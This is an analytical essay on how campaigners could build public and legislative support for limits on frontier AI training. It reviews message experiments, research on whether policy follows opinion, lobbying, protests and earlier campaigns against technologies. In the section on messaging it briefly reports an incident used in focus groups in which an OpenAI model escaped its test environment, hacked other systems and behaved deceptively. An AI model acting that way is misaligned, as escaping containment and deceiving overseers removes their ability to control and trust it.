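Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so they corrected for it, and only the figures with an asterisk remain significant at the usual 5% level. The one sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed that threshold and disappeared when they repeated the test with 4,800 people. So campaigners who talk about extinction are probably not making anyone care less about jobs or bias. But a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is a modest gain, and the question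 was whether AI could cause a catastrophe, not whether Congress should limit training. Hoes and Gilardi also collected petition signatures and views on AI policy, but their article concentrates on perceived risk.

Human extinction ranks low when researchers test which harms from AI would make people act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, set out a plan for message experiments in Britain and the United States in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In the British trial, published in March 2026, 3,467 adults read about different harms and reported how willing they were to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. The scores rank the harms, but they don't show how many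 extra signatures each text would bring or whether the signers would support a limit on training.

Extinction also came last in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 1,063 Americans 15 times to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18. Jobs came first on average, followed by children. The paper calls this "experimental validation", but the study had no comparison group and no measurement before and after, so it is a ranking of what people think would move them. The top ranking for jobs looks like a doubtful guide to action, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain. That may be why jobs came only halfway up Social Change Lab's index.

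Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction warnings failed because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They cite other research for each tendency but did not test whether any of them explains their own ranking. A simpler explanation is that many people don't find the warnings believable.

### Believable dangers and trusted messengers

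Two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026 support the simpler explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as evidence that catastrophe was a serious possibility. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Both groups took the future risks more seriously after hearing this version, and many people were horrified.

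The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions of the script, and they changed other parts of it too, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the difference was large, and other research also supports using concrete cases. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about deepfakes, harmful chatbots and other AI risks. Every story raised concern, and Ward's team recommended writing vividly and, ideally, giving the harm an identifiable victim. Extinction has no past victims to describe, so an incident like the one at OpenAI may be the nearest substitute.

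Having a scientist deliver a message seems to add little to its persuasiveness. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur and colleagues found that a negative message raised support for regulation about as much when it came from a journalist as when it came from a scientist. But it is easy to believe that AI uses a lot of energy. A scientist's authority might matter more for claims that people can't check themselves, such as that companies could lose control of an AI system.

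There is evidence on how voters respond to what religious leaders and politicians say about AI, but little on whether knowing who said it changes their response. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" won 60% agreement, and Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against "the working man" won 44%. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split voters 32% to 31%. The quotations differed widely in content, and the Pope's is hard to disagree with. Neither the Pope nor Hawley was calling for a limit on training in these quotations, so it remains unclear how much their endorsement of one would sway voters.

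### The argument that China will win

Opponents of limits on training most often say that China would carry on and overtake the United States. No recent randomised experiment appears to have measured how much this argument reduces support for limits. The best-known test, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, predates ChatGPT and did not involve a limit on training. Researchers gave Americans arguments about an arms race between the two countries, and concluded that warnings about the race need to explain the trade-offs between policies.

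Newer evidence comes from polls, which mention China to every respondent and so have no comparison group. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. To measure the effect of the China argument, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample a version of the question that doesn't mention China.

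Campaigners cannot count on public education to weaken the argument about China. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), people more familiar with AI were neither more nor less worried about China leading in it. A treaty may be a better answer. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's groups objected that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. But the group was small, and the treaty they supported does not exist yet.

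### Whether to lead with extinction

Stephen Clare argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that pausing AI may be good policy but is bad politics. Clare's model was opposition to new housing. Britain's Town and Country Planning Act of 1947 required builders to get permission but did not ban building, and opponents have used that process to slow projects without having to say they are against homes. Clare argued that AI campaigners should similarly insist that companies not release their largest models unless they can prove them safe. Clare thought this demand was also closer to what people worried about AI want, which is safe progress.

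Some readers replied that the two demands are equivalent because nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, but that is true only if campaigners decide what counts as proof. The FRONTIER Act calls for "adequate" precautions. A company can meet that standard by showing that expected benefits outweigh the risk, which might satisfy a voter who had supported "prove it's safe".

Others thought housing was a poor comparison because builders are much weaker than AI companies and no rival government is racing to build houses. One preferred the example of Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that wanted Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025. This reader thought the impossible date helped make 2050 a mainstream target. Another feared that partial rules would persuade the public that the danger had passed. One reply included survey estimates of 51% support for a pause and 70% support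 for a regulator like the one for food and drugs. That gap is real but smaller than the phrase "bad politics" suggests.

Some later evidence supports Clare's advice about wording. Voters prefer standards to a ban when pollsters make them choose, and the conservatives in Engagious's groups accepted specific measures but distrusted the idea of "more regulation". A campaign that replaced the word "pause" with "regulation" might therefore gain little among such conservatives. It would do better to name the test or the shutdown switch it wants.

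People who want to lead with extinction have two further arguments that message tests don't address. The first is that campaigners should be open about their reasons. If they believe AI could kill everyone and talk only about electricity bills, a journalist will eventually notice, and opponents will call the campaign a front. The second is that the law has to match the reason for it. Job losses and deepfakes come from how AI is used, so legislators can deal with them by regulating use. Stopping a training run makes most sense to someone who thinks the finished model might be too dangerous to exist, even locked inside its developer's building.

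Trippenbach and colleagues answer that few people will listen to that reasoning, so campaigners have to start with what people already worry about. Engagious recommends a sequence that partly satisfies both sides: first jobs, children and data centres, then the OpenAI incident, then catastrophe, and finally the proposed laws. On present evidence this seems the most sensible approach, because campaigners tell people the true reason for the laws after they have heard of a case that makes it credible.

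### Time and counter-arguments

Most of these researchers asked for people's views within minutes of showing them a message. To influence legislation, a change of opinion has to last until an election or a vote in Congress, and the effects of campaign messages can fade sooner. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing of television advertisements in the 2006 race for governor of Texas and found a large effect on voters that mostly disappeared within about a week. An account of an AI escaping its test environment may have a longer-lasting effect than a campaign advertisement, but testing this would require questioning the same people again a month later.

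Researchers have studied counter-arguments slightly more. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in 2025 and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still backed five proposals for regulating AI. This suggests that support for rules in general can survive the standard objection, although the survey doesn't show how much the objection reduced support.

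Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, but respondents did not believe its promises of longer lives, cheaper food and a richer economy. Companies with nine-figure budgets will find more persuasive messages. In Toscano and Stone's survey, the most popular pro-AI quotation was Altman's about faster scientific progress, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. An advertisement about one disease and one promising drug would be a much harder test of support for a pause than a script making broad promises.

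### Supporters who want something else

People who support AI limits because they worry about jobs may drop that support when a politician offers a different jobs policy. Blue Rose Research, which advises Democrats, combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos for *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) and found that populist messages about AI did better than messages on any other topic. The sample script includes a warning of mass unemployment and a promise of a new job, healthcare and secure housing, paid for by the companies that profit from AI, but no call to train fewer models. If Congress passed that programme, frontier developers could pay the tax and keep training as before.

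The experiments also measured the videos' success by support for the Democratic Party. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology, calls the accompanying survey "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". Its complaint about leading questions concerns the polling and doesn't refute the experiments. But a message that works by increasing voters' support for Democrats is a poor choice for a bill that needs Republican votes.

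Recruiting people through everyday worries could still help if some of them come to support limits on training as well. The 9-point rise that Jungherr and colleagues found shows that this can happen, at least for a few minutes. A better test would give one group a message about jobs and another a message about extinction, then ask both groups whether they support a cap on training and, separately, whether they would support a jobs guarantee instead.

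A campaign for stronger export controls on AI chips may not need the extinction argument. People in Engagious's groups supported all six policies put to them, including these controls, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. None of the six policies would have capped or paused training.

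## Turning opinion into pressure on legislators

Support for limits on AI has to reach legislators before it can change the law, and even very large majorities often fail to get the laws they want. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured background checks on all gun buyers. The following April, 54 of the 100 senators voted for an amendment extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online, but it needed 60 votes and failed. The House passed similar bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them. A 2022 law tightened checks on buyers under 21 without making checks universal.

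Senate rules were only part of the problem for gun background checks. In a 2013 Pew survey, people who prioritized gun rights were about four times as likely as those who prioritized gun control to have donated to a group working on the issue. Support for background checks was also weaker than the polls suggested, since Maine voters narrowly rejected them in a 2016 referendum. A pause on AI training has less support than background checks had, and only about 6% of American voters name AI as one of their top two issues.

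### Whether policy follows opinion

The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research in 2003 and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had tested for an effect. The effect was larger on issues that people cared about, and it remained after researchers accounted for the influence of interest groups and parties.

Most of those researchers had started from opinion polls, which tend to ask about subjects already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* started from hundreds of issues on the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000. It found little or no relationship between opinion and policy, and a negative one on the most salient issues. One likely reason is that popular ideas leave the news once Congress adopts them, while those it keeps rejecting can stay there for years.

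More recent figures from Congress fall between these two results. On 103 important bills between 2006 and 2022, Congress did what most Americans wanted 55% of the time. More popular bills were more likely to pass the House, but popularity made no difference in the Senate. Nearly half of the bills never got a floor vote in a chamber that had to approve them, usually the Senate.

American states do about as badly. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion on 39 policies in every state and found that policy matched the majority's view only half the time. Greater support did make a state more likely to adopt a policy, so a policy may need far more than 50% support before legislators act. Salience was one of the main things that narrowed the gap between policy and majority opinion. Individual state legislators' votes match majority opinion somewhat more often, 66% of the time according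 to Matsusaka (2025).

The best-known research on the subject found that ordinary voters have almost no influence on policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th income percentile, their stand-in for economic elites. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

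In a statistical model that included all three influences, elites had a weight of 0.76, interest groups 0.56 and average citizens 0.03. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when a fifth of the elite group favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. The chance stayed at around 30% whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens favoured the change.

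Critics have since weakened this result considerably. The preferences of the two income groups are so similar that a statistical model cannot easily separate their effects. Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which average citizens had a weight of about 0.4, and the method still estimated that weight as practically zero in more than a fifth of them. Gilens and Page replied to the simulation. But Bashir also counted who won when the two groups disagreed, and average citizens got their way about as often as elites. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90% of policies, and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements.

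Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, identified another problem, this one in Gilens's earlier work. Researchers trying to find out whose opinion counts had often kept only the policies on which income groups differed. A reader's comment on Gelman's post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. In the example, legislators give two income groups equal weight, so a policy's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support.

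| Policy | Middle-income support | High-income support | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, the chance of passing rises with middle-income support. Between B and C, however, middle-income support rises from 30% to 70% while the chance of passing stays at 50%. A researcher who looks only at those two would conclude that middle-income people have no influence, but the same reasoning implies that high-income people have none either.

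Enns found that proposals were more likely to become law when affluent people liked them more than others did, though he doubts this is a real advantage. Gelman thinks the looser claim that rich people have more influence is still right. Both agree that we can learn little about the super-rich from a survey of people at the 90th income percentile. The super-rich matter more here because the political committees opposing AI limits depend on very large donors.

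Two of Gilens and Page's findings hold up better and apply directly to AI. The first is that policy change of any kind is hard. By Bashir's count, when at least 80% of middle-income people wanted a change, they got it 47% of the time, and equally united elites got theirs only 52% of the time. This difficulty hinders a campaign for a new limit on training and helps a company that wants no limit.

Organised groups influence policy, and business has more of them. Gilens and Page found that the average business group had about as much influence as the average mass-membership group, but business groups together had nearly twice as much, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute. Businesses also rarely appeared on both sides of an issue. AI is a partial exception, since Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while other technology companies opposed it.

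Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, argues that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence company managers have over its rules. Culpepper's book compared the politics of corporate control in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the takeover rules they wanted because few voters followed the subject, but they had less success with executive pay, which angered the public. These are case studies, so they can't show how much attention a campaign needs. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper concluded that low-profile lobbying was still "alive and well" despite a decade of populism.

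If that is right, a campaign could get a law passed but lose the provisions that would make it effective. Voters may follow a vote on whether to regulate superintelligence, but hardly anyone outside the industry will notice whether officials may lower a compute threshold as well as raise it. A movement that wants a working limit needs public anger to advance a bill and a few people to read every draft.

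### Petitions, calls and letters

Signing a petition is the easiest thing a campaign can ask people to do, and there is little evidence that it changes legislators' votes. No field experiment appears to have isolated its effect on a legislature. In Britain, the House of Commons considers any petition with 100,000 signatures for debate. Petitions also give organisers a list of people they can later ask to do something harder.

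Researchers have tested the effect of calls and emails by choosing at random which legislators would receive them. In 2006, Daniel Bergan worked with groups emailing New Hampshire legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill, and found that the emails raised support for it by roughly 20 percentage points. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole found that calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill raised the chance of a state legislator voting for it by about 12 percentage points.

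These effects are large for such cheap tactics, but the estimates are imprecise. If half of Michigan's 148 legislators had received calls, the margin of error would have been about 16 points before any adjustment for party or past votes. State legislators also get far fewer messages than members of Congress, so each message is easier to notice.

Even a 12-point effect can decide only close votes. A campaign that reached 20 undecided senators would gain two or three votes. The 2013 background-check amendment fell six votes short. To gain six votes at that rate, a campaign would have had to reach 50 persuadable senators, and only 46 had voted no.

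How people contact legislators may matter too. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, over 90% of staff said a personal email or a visit from a constituent would influence an undecided member, while only about half said the same of form emails. Staff may exaggerate constituents' influence to flatter them, but it is plausible that personal contact matters more than form emails. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians weigh messages by their volume and the commitment behind them, and pay little attention to the prose. PauseAI has accordingly adopted Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. Here the aims of volume and commitment conflict, because an email that takes a minute to send is weak evidence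 that the sender will remember the issue at an election.

Contact also affects what legislators believe their voters want. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior congressional staff often misjudged opinion in their own districts, and that staff who had more contact with business groups were less accurate. Giving legislators accurate polling can change their votes. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and gave the district results to a random half of the state's House members. Those members then voted more in line with their districts than the other half did.

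That result hasn't held up everywhere. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators free access to data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at the data, and those who did were no better at estimating opinion afterwards. A national poll on superintelligence is therefore unlikely to sway a legislator who hasn't asked for it, though local polling on a bill due for a vote the next week has a better chance.

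### Meetings and briefings

A meeting gives campaigners time to explain a technical subject, but ordinary voters struggle to get one with senior officials. Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members about a bill. The group told a random selection of offices that the attendees were political donors and described them to the rest only as constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when told the attendees were donors. AI companies and their investors donate far more than PauseAI's volunteers, so they start with better access.

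Evidence on what briefings achieve is mixed. Adam Zelizer randomised which members of one state legislature received policy briefings on particular bills, and briefed members were considerably more likely to co-sponsor those bills. Zelizer and colleagues later ran four lobbying experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect. This may be because a briefing helps legislators who have no view and want information from someone they trust, while a lobbyist's pitch adds little when most members have already decided.

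Briefings might work better on AI than on most subjects, because many legislators know little about it and have no fixed position. ControlAI, a London campaign group, relies heavily on them. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians on the risk of extinction from AI, and by that December more than 100 had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. It has since briefed American congressional offices as well.

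A politician's public support means more than a count of campaign activities, because signing a statement carries a small risk and gives campaigners something to quote later. But most of the British supporters were not ministers, and members of the House of Lords do not face voters. Signing is also less risky than voting against one's party. Britain still has no statute that limits frontier AI training.

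Da Rui and Fournes say that briefings without public pressure tend to stall. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Her response fits Da Rui and Fournes's theory, but asking for more support is also a polite way to decline, and a legislator who does so may have other reasons for inaction that letters from the public wouldn't change.

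### Marches

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because protests are largest where the cause is already popular. Andreas Madestam and colleagues dealt with this problem by using rainfall to study the rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Rain kept people at home in some places, and it fell more or less by chance, so the researchers could compare wet and dry areas with the same normal likelihood of rain.

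Areas that stayed dry on the day of the rallies had larger turnouts and, a year and a half later, more Republican votes. Each additional protester produced an estimated 7 to 14 more Republican votes. Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that protest turnout can change how legislators vote.

The method assumes that rain affected politics only through the size of the rallies. Jonathan Mellon has catalogued 194 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could undermine that assumption in a particular study. The Tea Party also had wealthy backers, friendly television coverage and a major party ready to adopt its demands.

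Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons tracked 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, including one for gun control. The protests produced a lot of online activity but almost no change in opinions or voting intentions. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Those protests were among the largest in American history.

AI protests are tiny by comparison. In February 2026 hundreds of people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes put the number at 300 and call the march the largest AI safety protest up to then. If each marcher was worth as many votes as a Tea Party protester, the march would have moved between 2,100 and 4,200 votes, or about three to six in each of Britain's 650 constituencies, too few for any MP to notice in an election result. The march did get coverage from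 the BBC and MIT Technology Review, and newspapers in several countries used photographs of its placards demanding a pause to illustrate articles about public concern.

### What the AI groups can show

PauseAI has published the most detailed account of its own work. It has operated since 2023 on less than $600,000 in total, while the industry-backed network Leading the Future started with more than 160 times as much. Da Rui and Fournes report that on that budget PauseAI has built groups in more than 15 countries, and that about 200 people apply to volunteer every month. A campaign around the AI summit in India involved 12 chapters and sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. The German chapter has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag, and the French chapter got supporters to send decision-makers more than 1,000 emails about jobs.

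These figures describe effort, and Da Rui and Fournes don't identify a legislator who voted differently because of it. Their closest example is Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. They say the Brussels conference led him to suggest that the EU's code of practice include conditional restrictions on development above certain capability thresholds. Those restrictions would be a real limit, but so far they have only been suggested.

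PauseAI may have had more effect on a company. Its British chapter got 60 policymakers to sign an open letter criticising Google DeepMind over its safety commitments. The article that first reported the letter revealed that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests that embarrassment helped, though Google may have planned to give it anyway.

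PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders, trains volunteers to lobby congressional offices and holds protests. Its director, Holly Elmore, has said the protests are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. No published evidence links the group's lobbying meetings to a changed vote in Congress.

Groups with narrower demands have been more directly involved in legislation. Encode, which began as a student organisation, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill requiring safety precautions for the largest models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Encode then co-sponsored SB 53, which became law a year later. The group can fairly claim some credit for that law, though it doesn't limit training.

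Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington lobbying group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, and the progressive campaign organisation Demand Progress fought a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. State governors and attorneys general of both parties had also opposed the proposal, so nobody can say how many votes the groups changed. The groups were also trying to stop a new law, which is easier than passing one.

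| Group | Activity | Closest link to an official decision |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Emails in 14 countries, a 300-person march, briefings in Germany | A suggestion to tighten the EU's code of practice |
| PauseAI US | Volunteer lobbying and small protests | None documented |
| ControlAI | Briefings in Britain and the United States | Public backing from more than 100 British parliamentarians |
| Encode | Co-sponsoring state bills | SB 53 enacted, SB 1047 vetoed |
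| Americans for Responsible Innovation and Demand Progress | Lobbying against a block on state laws | The Senate's 99 to 1 vote |

Any of these groups could learn more about its own effect at little cost. ControlAI could list 200 legislators it has not yet met, brief a random 100 of them first, and compare how many in each half sign a statement or co-sponsor a bill within six months. PauseAI could do the same with emails. Its new system for logging contacts and replies would make this easier, but the group would have to avoid contacting some legislators for a while, which is hard for people who think time is short.

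### Small crowds and closed doors

A poorly attended protest can backfire by persuading a legislator that few people care. Organisers reply that they have to start somewhere, and that they want people and tools ready for a trigger event (an accident, scandal or disclosure that suddenly raises attention). After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany's long-established anti-nuclear movement quickly mounted large protests, while there was much less protest in countries without such a movement.

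Other people concerned about AI doubt that small protests grow into large ones. The demonstrations against SOPA, an American copyright bill, grew large quickly without months of small ones first, though whether older civil liberties networks made that possible is disputed. PauseAI has used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Da Rui and Fournes report only that volunteers found the message useful for understanding and explaining the news, so it is not yet clear that the system can bring out a crowd.

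A movement can also grow by attracting people who want something else. PauseAI organised the London march with groups that focus on present-day harms. Da Rui and Fournes say that at a meeting afterwards, those who had come for other reasons ended up supporting a pause, but people are more likely to express support for a pause at a meeting that follows a pause march. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on their post, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

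Campaigners who work with officials worry about losing access to them. At some PauseAI protests, people have chanted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are "reckless". The chant is mild for a street protest, but critics within the AI safety community call such events juvenile. No systematic evidence shows that the protests have reduced anyone's access. PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended, in the same month as the London march, so marching did not end its access in Brussels.

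Companies can also put pressure on advocacy groups. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small nonprofit, for its communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. A large company can afford legal disputes that would take up much of a small nonprofit's time.

### Civil disobedience and radical groups

PauseAI forbids illegal activity, but other opponents of AI do not. Members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent end to work on superintelligence, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices and told Transformer that a one-day protest was no way to pressure a company. The hunger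 strikers addressed their demands to the developers and gave legislators no proposal to vote on.

Sociologists call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderates by drawing attention to the cause and making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, using invented groups from the animal rights and climate movements. Participants who read about a radical group alongside a moderate one supported the moderate group more.

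Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, but radical demands did not. This weakens the case for demanding a permanent ban on the theory that it will make a temporary pause look like a compromise. It also gives little support to the idea that Extinction Rebellion's impossible 2025 deadline made a 2050 climate target seem reasonable, although a deadline repeated for years might work differently from a paragraph in an experiment.

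Real protests have produced similar results on a smaller scale. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not rule out other causes. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which took part in that research, told Transformer that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress on policy.

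Violent protest has a worse record than nonviolent protest. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Using rainfall in April 1968, Wasow estimated that violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 points. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza used a survey that was under way when a riot broke out in Barcelona, and found that support for the 15-M protest movement fell by about 12 points after the riot. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 nonviolent campaigns around the world and found that having an armed wing gave no consistent advantage and tended to reduce participation.

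Participants in the experiments that favour radical flanks were told clearly which group had done what. Voters who have barely heard of PauseAI or Stop AI may confuse the two, and a company under attack would have good reason to encourage the confusion. The danger became more concrete in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

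PauseAI's rules now address this problem. Da Rui and Fournes describe a violent faction acting in the movement's name as a risk that is reversible if the organisation responds quickly and catastrophic if it doesn't. PauseAI makes members sign a code of conduct, can withdraw its name from a chapter, and says it will publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence. These powers work on members but cannot stop a stranger who has read the warnings about extinction and decided to act alone.

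## Learning from earlier campaigns against a technology

Campaigners have restricted technologies that companies and governments badly wanted. European protesters kept genetically modified crops out of nearly all the continent's fields, and German protesters helped shut down the country's nuclear power industry, which had supplied about a fifth of its electricity. How much we can learn about AI from these cases depends on how closely they resemble it and on how many failed campaigns have been forgotten.

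### Choosing a fair comparison

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, compared AI with electricity, the printing press and other inventions that changed whole economies. Rulers who tried to keep such inventions out eventually gave in, and Suleyman expected AI to spread in the same way. Charlie Harrison, who studied protests against technologies as a summer researcher in 2023, thought this was the wrong comparison. Individual tinkerers produced many of those inventions, while a few very large companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison looked instead for technologies that were driven by similar forces and opposed out of similar fears. Suleyman's examples also cover very long periods. Ottoman rulers held back printing in Turkish until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, and most people who want a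 pause on AI would settle for a much shorter delay.

How closely an earlier campaign compares to one on AI depends largely on how much money companies stand to lose, whether giving up the technology weakens a country militarily, whether people can see the harm, and whether inspectors can detect cheating.

| Technology | Commercial prize | Military value | Visible harm | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
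| GM crops | $2.3 billion in seed sales in 1999 | None | None shown | Easy, by testing grain |
| Nuclear weapons | Defence contracts | Very high | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Easy for large tests and missile sites, hard for warheads |
| German nuclear power | About €73 billion in extra profit at stake in 2010 | Low | Chernobyl and Fukushima | Very easy |
| CFCs | Modest, with substitutes coming | Low | The ozone hole | Fairly easy, by sampling the air |
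| Frontier AI | Very large | High | Incidents, but no Chernobyl | Easy for large clusters, hard for the work inside them |

None of these cases matches AI in every column. The way researchers select cases can also make campaigns look more promising than they are. Harrison searched for technologies that had been restrained and had faced protests, so every case was at least a partial success. Suppose 50 campaigns had tried to stop a technology and five had won. Someone who studied only those five could describe how they won, but would not learn that only one in ten campaigns succeeded. Even if all five had broad coalitions, that would do little to prove that coalitions help, because the 45 losing campaigns might have had them too.

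Harrison also estimated how much protest contributed to each outcome:

influence = chance of the outcome with the protests − chance without them

| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Europe's halt to GM approvals | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20 to 40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5 to 15 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the 1970s | 5 to 25 |
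| Stricter international CFC rules from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

These estimates are one person's judgements. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians about them, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The estimates are most useful as a ranking, which places protest's influence on national decisions above its influence on treaties.

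### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by changing its genes directly, usually so that it survives a weedkiller or poisons insects. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of the technology, but green parties and environmental groups were already questioning its safety. In 1990 the European Union began requiring companies to get approval before releasing a GM organism. For several years approvals caused little trouble. By 1998 the EU had approved 16 products and another 11 were waiting for approval, according to *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006).

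Public attitudes began to change in 1996 because of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In March the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, after officials had spent years insisting that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments containing Monsanto's GM soya arrived, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow 2009) describes how a French newspaper warned of "mad soya" and Greenpeace activists delayed ships at several ports. The same kinds of officials who had vouched for beef were now vouching for GM soya, although it had nothing to do with BSE.

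Around the start of 1997, the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member governments. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned it. The Commission's scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but national ministers refused to overturn them. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) recounts that within three days newspapers were writing about designer babies and eugenics.

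Governments that had supported GM crops then started to retreat. In 1998 France refused to approve a GM oilseed rape that it had steered through the EU procedure, and Britain delayed commercial planting of weedkiller-resistant crops for three years while it ran farm trials. Iceland, a small British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and by 1999 retail chains across Europe had removed them from their own-brand products. Gaskell thinks most chains were protecting their market position. But shoppers in British focus groups took the withdrawals as proof of danger, and one complained of "eating these unsafe things for years".

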